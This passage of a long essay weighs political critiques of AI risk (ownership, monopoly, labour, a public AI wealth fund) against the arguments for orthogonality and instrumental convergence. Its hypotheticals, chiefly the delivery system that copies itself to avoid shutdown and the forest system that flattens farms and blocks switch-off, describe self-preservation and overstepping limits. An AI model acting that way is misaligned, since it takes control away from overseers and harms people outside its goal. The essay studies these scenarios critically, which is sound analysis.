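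Wage data support the third premise well. According to figures Butterick cites, American productivity grew by 96.7 per cent between 1948 and 1973, and wages by 91.3 per cent. Since 1973, productivity has grown by 74.4 per cent and wages by only 9.2 per cent. Economists dispute the size of this gap, which depends on how they count benefits and inflation, but the gap suggests that workers don't automatically share in what better machines produce.

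Owners and the public both want to avoid extinction, though. A shareholder may accept too high a risk of disaster, because she collects the profits while everyone shares the danger, but she gains nothing from the disaster itself. So the argument is more useful for predicting who will get the money than whether anyone will survive.

### Class, monopoly and work

Marx and Engels wrote in the 1840s that the ruling ideas of any period are the ideas of its ruling class. A Marxist who applies this to AI would expect a company's model to present the company's outlook as common sense, and public debate to focus on dangers that the owners don't mind discussing.

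Vinícius Portella makes roughly this claim in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (2026), an essay in the art journal e-flux. He complains that prominent institutions still get millions to talk about runaway AI, as if "alignment" were the greatest danger facing humanity. He is more afraid of an oligopoly of technology companies, which has turned the work of countless writers, artists and badly paid data workers into private property. He also thinks AI has stopped making steady progress, and cites the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5. But models stronger than GPT-5 had come out before his essay appeared.

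Portella's description of the owners doesn't fit Marx very well. He thinks they really believe in the all-powerful machine and got the idea from the same films as everybody else. By his own account, stories like this go back at least to *Frankenstein* in 1818, when there were no AI companies for them to serve. A Marxist could answer that the owners' interests explain which of the old stories attract funding today. That is plausible but needs evidence about the funding.

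Marx also wrote that workers took time to learn to attack the way capital used machines rather than the machines themselves. Butterick thinks critics of AI should apply the same lesson to its effects on jobs and wealth. But he accepts that some risks, such as AI-assisted hacking, come from abilities that earlier technology lacked. The risk from a machine that pursued its own goals would surely be one of these, since looms had no goals. The history of looms therefore can't show that such a machine would be safe under better owners.

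Anti-monopoly critics worry about market power, and they count many capitalists among the losers. Butterick, whose argument comes close to this version, imagines what will happen to large law firms. At first, start-ups rent models from the big AI companies, adapt them to legal work and sell the result to the firms. Once this proves profitable, the AI companies can sell to the firms directly. The firms replace expensive lawyers with software that any rival can also rent, so they have less to justify premium fees. They merge until only a handful remain, all buying from the same few AI companies.

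This outcome depends on the number of suppliers staying small. If dozens of companies sold equally good models, competition would push the price down and the law firms' clients would keep most of the savings.

A third group of critics starts with what AI does to people at work. Ted Chiang does this in a 2023 New Yorker essay comparing AI to McKinsey, a management consultancy. Bruce Schneier (2023), a security expert, quotes its central passage in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*. Chiang asks readers to imagine a semi-autonomous AI that is entirely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. He calls this the dream of many AI researchers, and says such software could easily do as much harm as McKinsey has.

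In the stories about paper clips and strawberries, things go wrong because the machine doesn't do what its owner wants. In Chiang's example, the machine does what its owner wants and still causes harm, because the owner wants to cut costs at other people's expense.

An AI company might reply that it will build a system that refuses to do such things, but Chiang argues that somebody will always be able to build one that puts shareholder value first, and most companies will prefer it. He compares the company's plan to fighting McKinsey by founding a consultancy that gives only socially beneficial advice. Large companies would go on hiring McKinsey, because its advice would do more for their shareholders.

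Chiang has a good argument against relying on one company's good example. It is weaker against legislation, since a company can't buy an AI that nobody may legally sell. He explains why the market would select an obedient AI's values, but he hasn't shown that those values don't matter. His obedient AI does harm because it puts its owner's wishes above everyone else's interests, which is a fact about its values.

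One of Schneier's readers objected that Chiang writes as if nobody could be both a worker and a shareholder. Many people are both, for instance through their pensions. But few own enough shares for the dividends to replace a lost salary.

Besides their pay, workers might lose control over how they work. Ansar Fayyazuddin makes this argument in *AI* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Against the Current, using Marx's distinction between tools and machinery. A worker uses a tool for her own task, whereas machinery sets the pace of her work. An AI that summarises documents seems like a tool as long as people are free to ignore it. Once managers increase everyone's workload, workers have little time to read whole documents and have to rely on the summaries.

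Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a software engineer in a similar position. When he is stuck on a hard problem, his colleagues ask why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He does, and Claude produces an impressive answer within a few minutes. He minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority, though he doesn't mind having the answer.

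These complaints depend less on forecasts than the others do, because even AI that works badly can make work worse. Fayyazuddin fears that screenwriters will end up tidying the drivel a chatbot produces. Butterick mentions the technology critic Ed Zitron's suggestion that AI can replace a worker without matching her output if it matches an executive's idea of what her work looks like.

### If AI works as intended

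Butterick represents plaintiffs in several lawsuits about AI, so he isn't a neutral observer. But in his main argument he grants the AI companies nearly everything they promise. He assumes that machines take over much of the work and that people still become materially better off. He calls these gains "goodies" and asks who will hand them out.

He thinks AI companies will never accept the taxes a government would need to provide these benefits. The government would also be short of money, because income and payroll taxes, which supplied 48 and 36 per cent of its revenue in 2023, fall when people lose their jobs. So he expects the companies to provide the benefits themselves, perhaps including food and health care, as employers did in nineteenth-century company towns.

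People would then depend on private contracts for things they used to get from the state. Someone who insults the American government still receives her unemployment cheque because the constitution protects her speech, but an AI company could cut her off for what she says. Butterick expects citizens in this position to side with the companies in conflicts with the government.

In earlier conflicts with industry, workers had leverage because they could vote and because employers needed their labour. Butterick thinks that AI would take away workers' leverage over employers, which would also weaken their power as voters. He quotes an unnamed AI chief executive who agrees that democracy depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value".

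This story is a serious objection to the idea that alignment would be enough, because it doesn't require a malfunction or a villain. Its political step is doubtful, since people can depend on a company and still vote to regulate it. According to *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, polls routinely show that Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Butterick could reply that most of those Americans still have jobs, so the polls don't show how they would vote if they depended on an AI company.

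He uses petrostates, countries whose wealth comes mostly from oil or gas, as historical evidence. A ruler who lives on oil revenue doesn't need to tax his people much, so he doesn't need their consent. Qatar and Saudi Arabia give their citizens generous benefits but no democracy. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez won the 1998 election, spent oil money on social programmes, and used the resulting popularity to end term limits and take control of the courts.

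Norway is an awkward case because it is still a healthy democracy, even though its public fund for surplus oil revenue now holds more than $2 trillion. Butterick complains that the money has made the government less disciplined and encouraged people to drop out of education. Even if he is right, Norwegians can still vote their government out.

He also doesn't discuss a problem with the comparison. The state controls most of the oil money in Venezuela, Norway and the Gulf monarchies, but private companies control the AI money in the future he imagines. Petrostates are therefore better evidence about public ownership, which is the remedy that many other ownership-first critics want.

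### Who should own it instead?

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. Quartz (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual AI revenue.

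Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who devised the tax, explain that the companies would issue new shares to pay it. A company with 100 shares, for example, would give the public half ownership by creating another 100 and handing them to a public fund. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. As a precedent, the professors cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of Chesapeake Bay.

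Sanders estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion. According to The Center Square, it could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, which is too little to live on. The fund's voting rights might matter more than the payments. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares, and the fund would have seats on the companies' boards. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

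One policy analyst told The Center Square that the bill was "nutty", and others said it would drive AI companies abroad. Butterick's doubts about public stakes are harder to dismiss, because he shares many of Sanders's aims. Discussing a different proposal, in which the government would buy shares in AI companies, he says that a stake might make it reluctant to regulate them, and that he would prefer ordinary taxes. Under Sanders's bill, the government would not pay for its shares, but it would have the same conflict of interest. If the commission voted to slow AI down, it would probably reduce the value of the fund that pays for everyone's $1,000.

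The president's power to nominate commissioners is another weakness, given what Chávez did with Venezuela's oil company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the commission would be bipartisan and modelled on the Federal Reserve to protect it from political pressure. They are more worried about the voluntary scheme that Trump and Altman said they preferred. They expect companies to negotiate it in private, give the public non-voting shares, and get lighter regulation in return. Such a scheme might change who receives the money but would leave the same people in charge.

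Other critics put more faith in workers. Hollywood's writers went on strike from May to September 2023, and one of their main demands was to keep AI out of their workplaces. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, thinks only the state, and perhaps a militant union, can control what companies do. His interview, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, treats profit as a reason for firms to push risks onto everyone else. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI can do the strikers' jobs, the strikers lose that power, so unions would have to win permanent rights while employers still need human workers. Butterick thinks for now the companies need the public more than the public needs them.

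Antitrust law, which governments use to block mergers and break up monopolies, is the natural remedy for Butterick's law firms. It would give them more suppliers to choose from and make any one company less able to dictate to a government. It might also make AI more dangerous, because close competition leaves companies less time for safety tests. Breaking up the industry would therefore work best alongside rules that apply to every competitor.

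### The left disagrees about the machine

Critics who put ownership first disagree about whether the machine itself could be dangerous. On Kelly Hayes's Truthout podcast in 2023, the technology writer Paris Marx called the idea that intelligent machines might eradicate humanity "total fantasy". Hayes added that it doesn't matter whether technology leaders believe the idea, only whom it empowers.

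Paris Marx said that such talk distracts people from harms like Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to look for overpaid welfare claimants. It sent out a great many demands for repayment based on wrong calculations. Some people lost their homes, and some killed themselves. Robodebt shows how badly a government can harm poor people with software, but it doesn't show that private ownership is the problem or that worse things can't happen.

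Cory Doctorow, who reported Stross's talk about slow AIs, has since criticised the AI industry at greater length. He uses the phrase "reverse centaur" for a worker who assists a machine that ought to be assisting her. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* accepts much of his case against the companies, including his point that they need investors and customers to think AI is inevitable, but rejects his conclusion that catastrophic risk is a marketing ploy. A company can exaggerate a danger to attract investors even if the danger is real.

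In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and ceded the debate to the right. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* replies by pointing to the writers' strike, local campaigns against data centres and popular state laws. These examples are good evidence that left-wing critics are persuading people, but they don't show that the critics are right about what AI can do.

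In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy writes as a progressive who shares Kagan-Kans's fear that the left could lose the political battle over AI. As she summarizes his argument, the left makes itself irrelevant when it dismisses AI as "fancy autocomplete", because most of the public now regards AI as revolutionary. The dismissal also conflicts with the left's own warnings, since fancy autocomplete could make work more tedious but couldn't cause the mass unemployment on which Butterick's argument depends.

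The journalist Garrison Lovely accepts both the case against AI companies and the danger from AI itself. His 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, presents the conflict as one between capitalism and humanity. He writes that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no risk of joining a union. But he thinks a disobedient one could be worse, and he isn't reassured when friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence.

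Lovely's best argument connects the two dangers. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. Its owners would defend it, so at first it wouldn't need to defend itself. This is his answer to people who often say that somebody can unplug an AI if it misbehaves.

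He also told Robinson how commercial pressure had affected alignment research at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI then had. About a year later OpenAI had disbanded the team and both its leaders had left, one of them complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. According to one report, the team never got the promised computing power.

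In *Obsolete* (2026), Lovely calls the attempt to replace human labour an "inequality engine". He sets out the problem in more detail in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, where he divides what he calls the Alignment Polycrisis into four layers:

- **Technical:** getting machines to do what people want.
- **Normative:** wanting the right things.
- **Economic:** unregulated competitors will do only as much alignment as helps them compete.
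- **Geopolitical:** fear of foreign adversaries drives countries into a race that makes everyone less safe.

Lovely concludes that solving the alignment problem is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It isn't sufficient because a perfectly obedient machine could still make most people unemployed and a few people extremely powerful. It is unnecessary only if nobody builds the machine, which is what Lovely wants. At first he looked for milder proposals so that people wouldn't think he was naive, but he changed his mind, partly because of the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with turning Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

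Lovely's position is more consistent than those on either side. If AI will be powerful enough to make human labour worthless, it will probably be powerful enough to do serious damage by pursuing the wrong goal. A critic who believes in only the first danger would have to explain why a machine that can do everybody's job would never do anything its owner didn't intend.

### One machine, three owners

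Suppose a superintelligent system can run a delivery business without any of its 10,000 employees. The system could belong to a private firm, the state, or a cooperative in which each worker has one vote. Suppose first that it always does what its owner wants.

The firm dismisses the workers, and its shareholders keep what it used to spend on wages. The cooperative's members vote to stop working and keep paying themselves. The state could share the savings with everyone, as Norway shares its oil money, or use them to buy support, as Chávez did. As ownership-first critics say, the owner's identity matters enormously to the 10,000 workers.

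The cooperative is less attractive to outsiders. Drivers at rival businesses lose their jobs because they can't compete with the machine, and neither they nor any other outsiders have a vote in the cooperative that owns it. Ten thousand people who owned a superintelligence would be a tiny elite, even if they had once been van drivers.

The state is the hardest of the three owners to judge, because a superintelligence could do far more than deliver parcels. An elected government answers to more people than a firm or a cooperative does, but it also has an army. Dictatorships sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, as Lovely points out, and machines that always obeyed would never refuse.

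Now suppose the system isn't quite obedient. Its training has left it with the goal of making as many deliveries as possible, and it works out that it will make fewer if anyone switches it off. It copies itself onto other computers and starts acquiring vehicles, fuel and land. Selling the system to a different owner would change nothing, because its reasons for resisting shutdown don't depend on who owns it.

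The owner matters more beforehand. A firm may cut its tests short because a competitor is about to launch. A state may do the same because it fears another state, and Lovely thinks competition between countries is even more dangerous than competition between companies. The Chernobyl disaster and a deadly anthrax leak from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk both happened in the Soviet Union, which had no shareholders. A cooperative's members would lose their own incomes if they voted to switch off the AI.

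Members might also trust the machine too much. Fayyazuddin cites a simulation in which an automated system wrongly warned airline pilots of an engine failure. Three quarters of them followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those who used a paper checklist. Members who rely on a superintelligence may struggle to vote against its advice, especially when it has usually been right.

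A single public owner with no rivals could avoid some of this pressure, and might spend ten years testing the system before using it. But the owner's inspectors would still have to find out what the system was trying to do, because they couldn't learn this from who owned it.

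## The reply that the argument's logic does not depend on anyone's politics

Defenders of the value argument ask these critics to say which premise is capitalist, libertarian or utopian. They add that people with very different politics have made the argument. According to *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, the worry first appeared in fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and Alan Turing took it up in 1951. All three wrote before today's AI start-ups existed, so they can't have been defending them. But people who disagree about politics can still share a mistake, so a better test is to ask what political beliefs someone must hold to accept each premise.

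### Power and goals

The premise that advanced AI will have great influence is a forecast. A communist, a conservative and a libertarian could all accept it and still disagree about whether to nationalise, ban or sell the technology.

In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch makes the same complaint as Morozov, that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable. It quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI". The claim that a powerful AI's values would matter if one were built does not depend on sharing that confidence.

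Other sceptics say that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous machine. They can decline to build it, keep control of its electricity and chips, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that these chances would help much once a superintelligence exists, because by definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. Declining to build it is more promising, and whether governments would do so is a political question. Pessimism about governments can therefore raise someone's estimate of the danger, though it doesn't affect whether a powerful machine's goals would matter.

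The premise that AI will act on goals is partly a forecast about what people will choose to build. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks it far from obvious that a capable system must have goals. But he expects people to build systems with goals, because a machine that can carry out a plan by itself can replace human labour. Developers already put language models inside software that takes an objective in plain words, has the model write a plan, carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

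Capitalism comes into the argument here as one reason to expect such machines. But anyone who thinks employers want to replace workers already accepts this reason, and Marxists accept it more firmly than most.

### Whether a clever machine would be good

The premise that good goals won't come by default rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent. Bostrom introduces the thesis by warning against projecting human traits onto other minds. He takes an example from Yudkowsky, the old science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had given a giant insect the desires of a human male. Bostrom thinks people make the same mistake when they expect a machine to have human motives, whether greed or kindness. His own examples of goals a machine could have are counting the grains of sand on an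 island and calculating the digits of pi forever.

The thesis does require a view about minds. Its simplest support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about right and wrong and still have no desire to do right.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, though. Even if moral facts exist and everyone who fully understands them wants to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty people use to understand those facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a man could still be an excellent planner, for example by scheduling all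 his dental work for Tuesdays.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, which says that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist, both in theory and as physical machines. His and Bostrom's arguments are about what is possible, and don't show what engineers are likely to produce.

People who reject the thesis also argue about minds and morals, and a voter of any party could accept either of these two objections. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and nobody can detach its intelligence from its values. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, a machine that was a genuine moral agent would adopt them, whatever its designers wanted.

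The biological objection shows that evolved minds have values, but not that those values are good. Carlsmith retells an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

Marc Andreessen also rejects the picture of a brilliant machine with a stupid goal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out his reasoning, which includes the claim that the imagined AI is contradictory because it is clever enough to destroy the world yet limited enough to follow a rule blindly. Chiang makes nearly the same complaint when he says that the strawberry picker lacks insight. If accepting the orthogonality thesis were a sign of capitalist beliefs, it would be odd for a venture capitalist and a critic of capitalism to reject it for much the same reason.

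### A machine that looks after a forest

Instrumental convergence looks more suspicious. Carlsmith quotes the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, who called Bostrom's list of widely useful means a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that AI believers in Silicon Valley seem to follow themselves. One way to test this suspicion is to apply the list to a goal no company would have.

Suppose a conservation charity builds a superintelligent system and gives it a single goal, to keep an ancient forest standing for as long as possible. It sells nothing and has no competitors. Bostrom's list has five items, and the system has a use for all of them:

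- **Self-preservation.** If somebody switches it off, it can't put out next summer's fire.
- **Keeping its goal.** A future government might reset it to produce timber.
- **Better thinking.** It could predict droughts and beetle outbreaks earlier.
- **Better technology.** It could detect smoke sooner and breed hardier trees.
- **Resources.** It could use more water, more electricity and a wide strip of bare land around the forest.

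To see how this becomes dangerous, suppose the forest has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century if the system stays inside the boundary fence. Flattening the surrounding farms to make a firebreak raises the chance to 96 per cent, and preventing anyone from ever switching the system off raises it to 99. A system whose only goal is the forest's survival would do both. It would not be seeking profit or acting out of hostility to the farmers, whose welfare is not part of its goal.

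Limiting a superintelligence's goal to one small region doesn't help much. Bostrom points out that such a system could still use resources from everywhere else to build defences for the region and computers for planning.

A critic could answer that the argument still relies on market thinking, because it assumes that more is always better. Bostrom replies with the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can count them again to be sure, then build better instruments and recount. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine keeps checking as long as doing so has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

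This reply works only if the machine maximises a score. A forest system that needed only a 90 per cent chance of success would leave the farmers alone. The critic has therefore found a real assumption, but it concerns how engineers design the machine, and a state forestry service could make the same design mistake.

Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on maximisation, and cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The designers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps even though nothing in the game had a price, and the hiders locked ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. The experiment shows that simple systems can discover the value of resources. It doesn't show that training can't stop them from seizing resources, because nobody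 was trying to discourage this behaviour.

### From useful power to catastrophe

The most serious recent objection to this part of the argument comes from the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
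- They will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad doesn't deny that power is useful, but he thinks the step from that claim to catastrophe needs much more support. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A forest system that cared about farmers as well as trees might behave just as decently. To predict a catastrophe, a defender of the argument has to show that developers will build machines that barely care about what happens to people.

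Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, and it refused because the plan would cause unnecessary harm. One chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what a much more powerful system would do. Carlsmith also expects advanced systems to understand what people want, and thinks the hard part is getting them to care about it for its own sake. But a machine that understands ordinary morality is less likely to take an order as literally as Russell's does.

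Thorstad also attacks attempts to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. In their model, a switched-off machine stays in one state for ever, while a running machine can still reach many. Most ways of shuffling the values that the machine gives to the states favour staying on.

Thorstad answers by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting, most machines would choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. A defender could say that a clever machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the machine would do.

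Tarsney defends a more modest version of convergence. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Suppose a wide door leaves outcomes A, B and C open, and a narrow door leaves only A and B. Whatever the agent prefers, the wide door is never worse for it, and is better whenever C is its favourite. If every ranking is equally likely, and the agent tosses a coin when the doors are equally good, it takes the wide door two times in three.

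Often, though, neither option offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise any one of them to a probability of a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. For the forest system, one outcome, a great fire, is bad and the other three are fine. It prefers the veto, because a boost would leave a one in six chance of fire. A theorem-proving machine whose only goal is a particular proof prefers the boost, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. An observer therefore has to know something about an agent's goals to predict which option it will choose.

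*The Veto Variable* (2026), another defence of convergence, treats people's ability to override a machine as an obstacle to the machine's goal, whatever that goal is. But it concedes that its argument identifies an incentive and does not predict what the machine will do, because it shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength.

These objections to the default premise are serious. They concern what machines will value and how training will shape them, and none refers to capitalism. Thorstad concludes that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires substantial assumptions about a machine's design, learning and training. A critic can reasonably ask whether any of those assumptions is political, but must say which one.

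### Kings, armies and corporations

Another way to look for hidden politics is to replace "AI" in the conditional claim with other powerful actors and see who still agrees. If a king has great power and acts on goals, his goals shape what happens to his subjects. The same is true of an army that can overthrow the government and of a corporation that dominates a town. People on the left often make the claim about corporations, as Chiang does about Facebook.

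Convergence also holds after the substitution, because people with different goals can need the same means. A king needs taxes whether he wants to build cathedrals or conquer territory, and a general has to seize the capital whether he plans to restore democracy or abolish it.

The claim fails for a hammer or a loom, which can do great harm but has no goals. Critics who regard AI as machinery will say it should be compared to a loom rather than a king. They may be right, but then they disagree with the defenders about what AI will be like, and they can argue that without bringing up anyone's politics.

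The same test gives much less support to the priority claim. After centuries of thinking about powerful kings, most people now recommend parliaments, courts and elections rather than a better king. Civilians control armies by paying them and choosing their commanders, and governments restrain corporations by law. In each case, most people think institutions matter more than the private values of whoever holds power. A critic can accept the conditional claim and still argue that institutions matter more than a powerful AI's values.

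A defender will answer that these institutions work because the powerful depend on other people. A king needs tax collectors and soldiers. Carlsmith notes that human abilities and human values limit what corporations do, and that these limits wouldn't apply to a corporation with no humans in it. A parliament that can refuse a king money may not be able to refuse a superintelligence anything, and swapping one noun for the other in the argument can't settle whether it could.

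### Whose values, and whose hands

The argument becomes openly political when someone has to say what alignment is for. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour by what a system's designers intended. In his example, the designers want an AI to send electricity to towns A and B, but during certain storms it supplies only town A, so its behaviour is misaligned. If they had wanted it to supply only town A, the same behaviour would have been aligned.

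Bostrom makes a similar point about technology in general. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite weavers who expected their skills to lose value may have had good reason to oppose them. Whether a machine is an improvement depends on whose goals we judge it by. Appealing to "human values" doesn't settle whose goals to use, since the weavers and the mill owners were all human and their goals conflicted.

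The moral realism in *Against Coercion* would make the builders' politics irrelevant, because a machine that discovered the moral truth would follow it whoever had built it. But people who disagree about morality would also disagree about whether the machine had discovered it.

Who does the aligning matters for the same reason. One of Bostrom's three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want is to find out who will build it and what goals they will give it, assuming they are competent enough to succeed. Even firm defenders of the argument accept that giving the machine its intended goals isn't enough. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who set out to rebut the sceptics in *AI Risk Skepticism*, write that "the right machine, in the wrong hands, is a disaster".

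Some critics go further and say that people are the only danger. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that every AI disaster needs a reckless developer, a foolish regulator or a malicious user, so society could deal with those people instead of studying rogue machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research teams, none of them reckless, could publish results that are dangerous in combination. A critic can call that carelessness too, but on such a broad definition every technological accident is due to human frailty, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to work on. Somebody still has to study the machines to learn which kinds of carelessness are most dangerous.

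### One machine or many

The forest system was frightening partly because nothing else in the story was powerful enough to stop it. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions are about what he calls a singleton, an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide policy for the whole world. He says rivals complicate the reasons for seeking power in ways nobody fully understands.

Tarsney reaches a similar result mathematically. Near-absolute power would tempt almost any agent that maximises expected utility, unless the agent expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, convergence may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

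Whether AI power ends up in one place depends on antitrust law, export controls and treaties as well as on technology. Assuming that a single system will win is therefore a political forecast. If Silicon Valley's idea of a winner-take-all market has influenced the argument, it has probably done so through this assumption.

Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on a single system winning, because many separate systems could together disempower people. Tarsney adds that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. But once they want different things and won't give way, each has power only if the others lack it. Spreading AI among many owners might make seizing power less tempting, but it wouldn't protect people from many AI systems whose goals all differed from theirs.

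### How much the reply protects

The defenders' reply fully protects the conditional claim, which someone can accept without any view about markets, the state or the far future. It also answers the charge that the default premise is capitalism in disguise, but it does not answer Thorstad's objections, which do not depend on alignment researchers' politics.

This reply does much less to protect the claim that a powerful AI's values matter most, because that claim depends on how well human institutions work. Someone who expects regulators and unions to keep control of a superintelligence will rank those institutions first, while someone who expects it to evade them will care most about its values, because nothing else would restrain it. They disagree partly about politics and partly about how capable the machine will be.

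## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Few people have worked through Carlsmith's premises or Tarsney's theorems themselves, so most people who take the value argument seriously do so partly because they trust someone who has. Hearing that the logic is free of politics doesn't help them much, because they are relying on the judgement of alignment researchers, which politics could have distorted. So a critic who finds no fault in the premises may still have something useful to say about the people who accept them.

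### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is to conclude that a belief is false from the way people came to hold it. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. This history doesn't make smoking any safer, so a smoker who rejected the finding because of who made it would commit the genetic fallacy.

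In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach warned against confusing how someone discovers a theory with what justifies it. Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) explains that Reichenbach seems to have had a political reason for the distinction. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he was writing in Istanbul because they had dismissed him from his post in Berlin. Srinivasan jokes that nothing of philosophical interest follows from this story if Reichenbach was right.

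Srinivasan's oldest example is very close to Chiang's projection critique. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes observed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies and clothes, and said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. This doesn't prove that the gods look nothing like people, but most readers feel that it somehow damages the belief that they do. Srinivasan thinks this is because the Greeks pictured their gods this way out of vanity, and nobody has an independent reason to expect vanity to produce true beliefs about gods. She calls this fault "alethic indifference", meaning indifference to truth.

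The philosopher Justin McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, denies that there is a genetic fallacy, because the origin of a belief is sometimes good evidence about whether it is true. If 90 per cent of the marbles in an urn are white, someone who draws one without looking has good reason to think it is white. Likewise, a belief from a source that is right nine times in ten is probably true.

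Rationalists, who have done much to spread the value argument, also accept that a belief's origin can bear on whether to trust it. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand the program that found it, although they can't check the search. Rationalists who accept this can hardly object when a critic asks what produced their own beliefs.

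In McBrayer's most useful example, a driver believes her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full." If she learns that the wire between the tank and the gauge is disconnected, she loses her reason for the belief but gains no reason to think the tank is empty. If she learns instead that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge shows "full" when the tank is empty, she should expect to run out of fuel.

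In the usual telling, the chemist August Kekulé got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake eating its tail, and later confirmed it by experiment. The dream caused the belief but was not his evidence for it, so finding out that dreams are unreliable does not weaken the experimental evidence.

Someone who fears AI only because Stephen Hawking did loses their reason for the fear if a critic shows that Hawking would have been afraid whatever the facts were. But if they have checked the steps in Bostrom's reasoning for themselves, it doesn't matter where they first came across the idea, even if it was in a film.

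### A group that would agree either way

Srinivasan's teaching notes, *Genealogy of Belief* (2015), describe a genealogical debunking argument as one that starts from the causes of a belief and concludes that the belief is poorly supported. In the usual version, the belief lacks support because its holders would have it whether or not it was true. Probability theory shows exactly what support such an argument can remove.

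When someone learns that a group endorses a claim, she should update her odds like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance the group endorses the claim if it is true ÷ chance the group endorses it if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then hears that a group endorses it. If the group would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 whether it was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. Her odds stay at 1 to 4, so the endorsement is not evidence for or against the claim.

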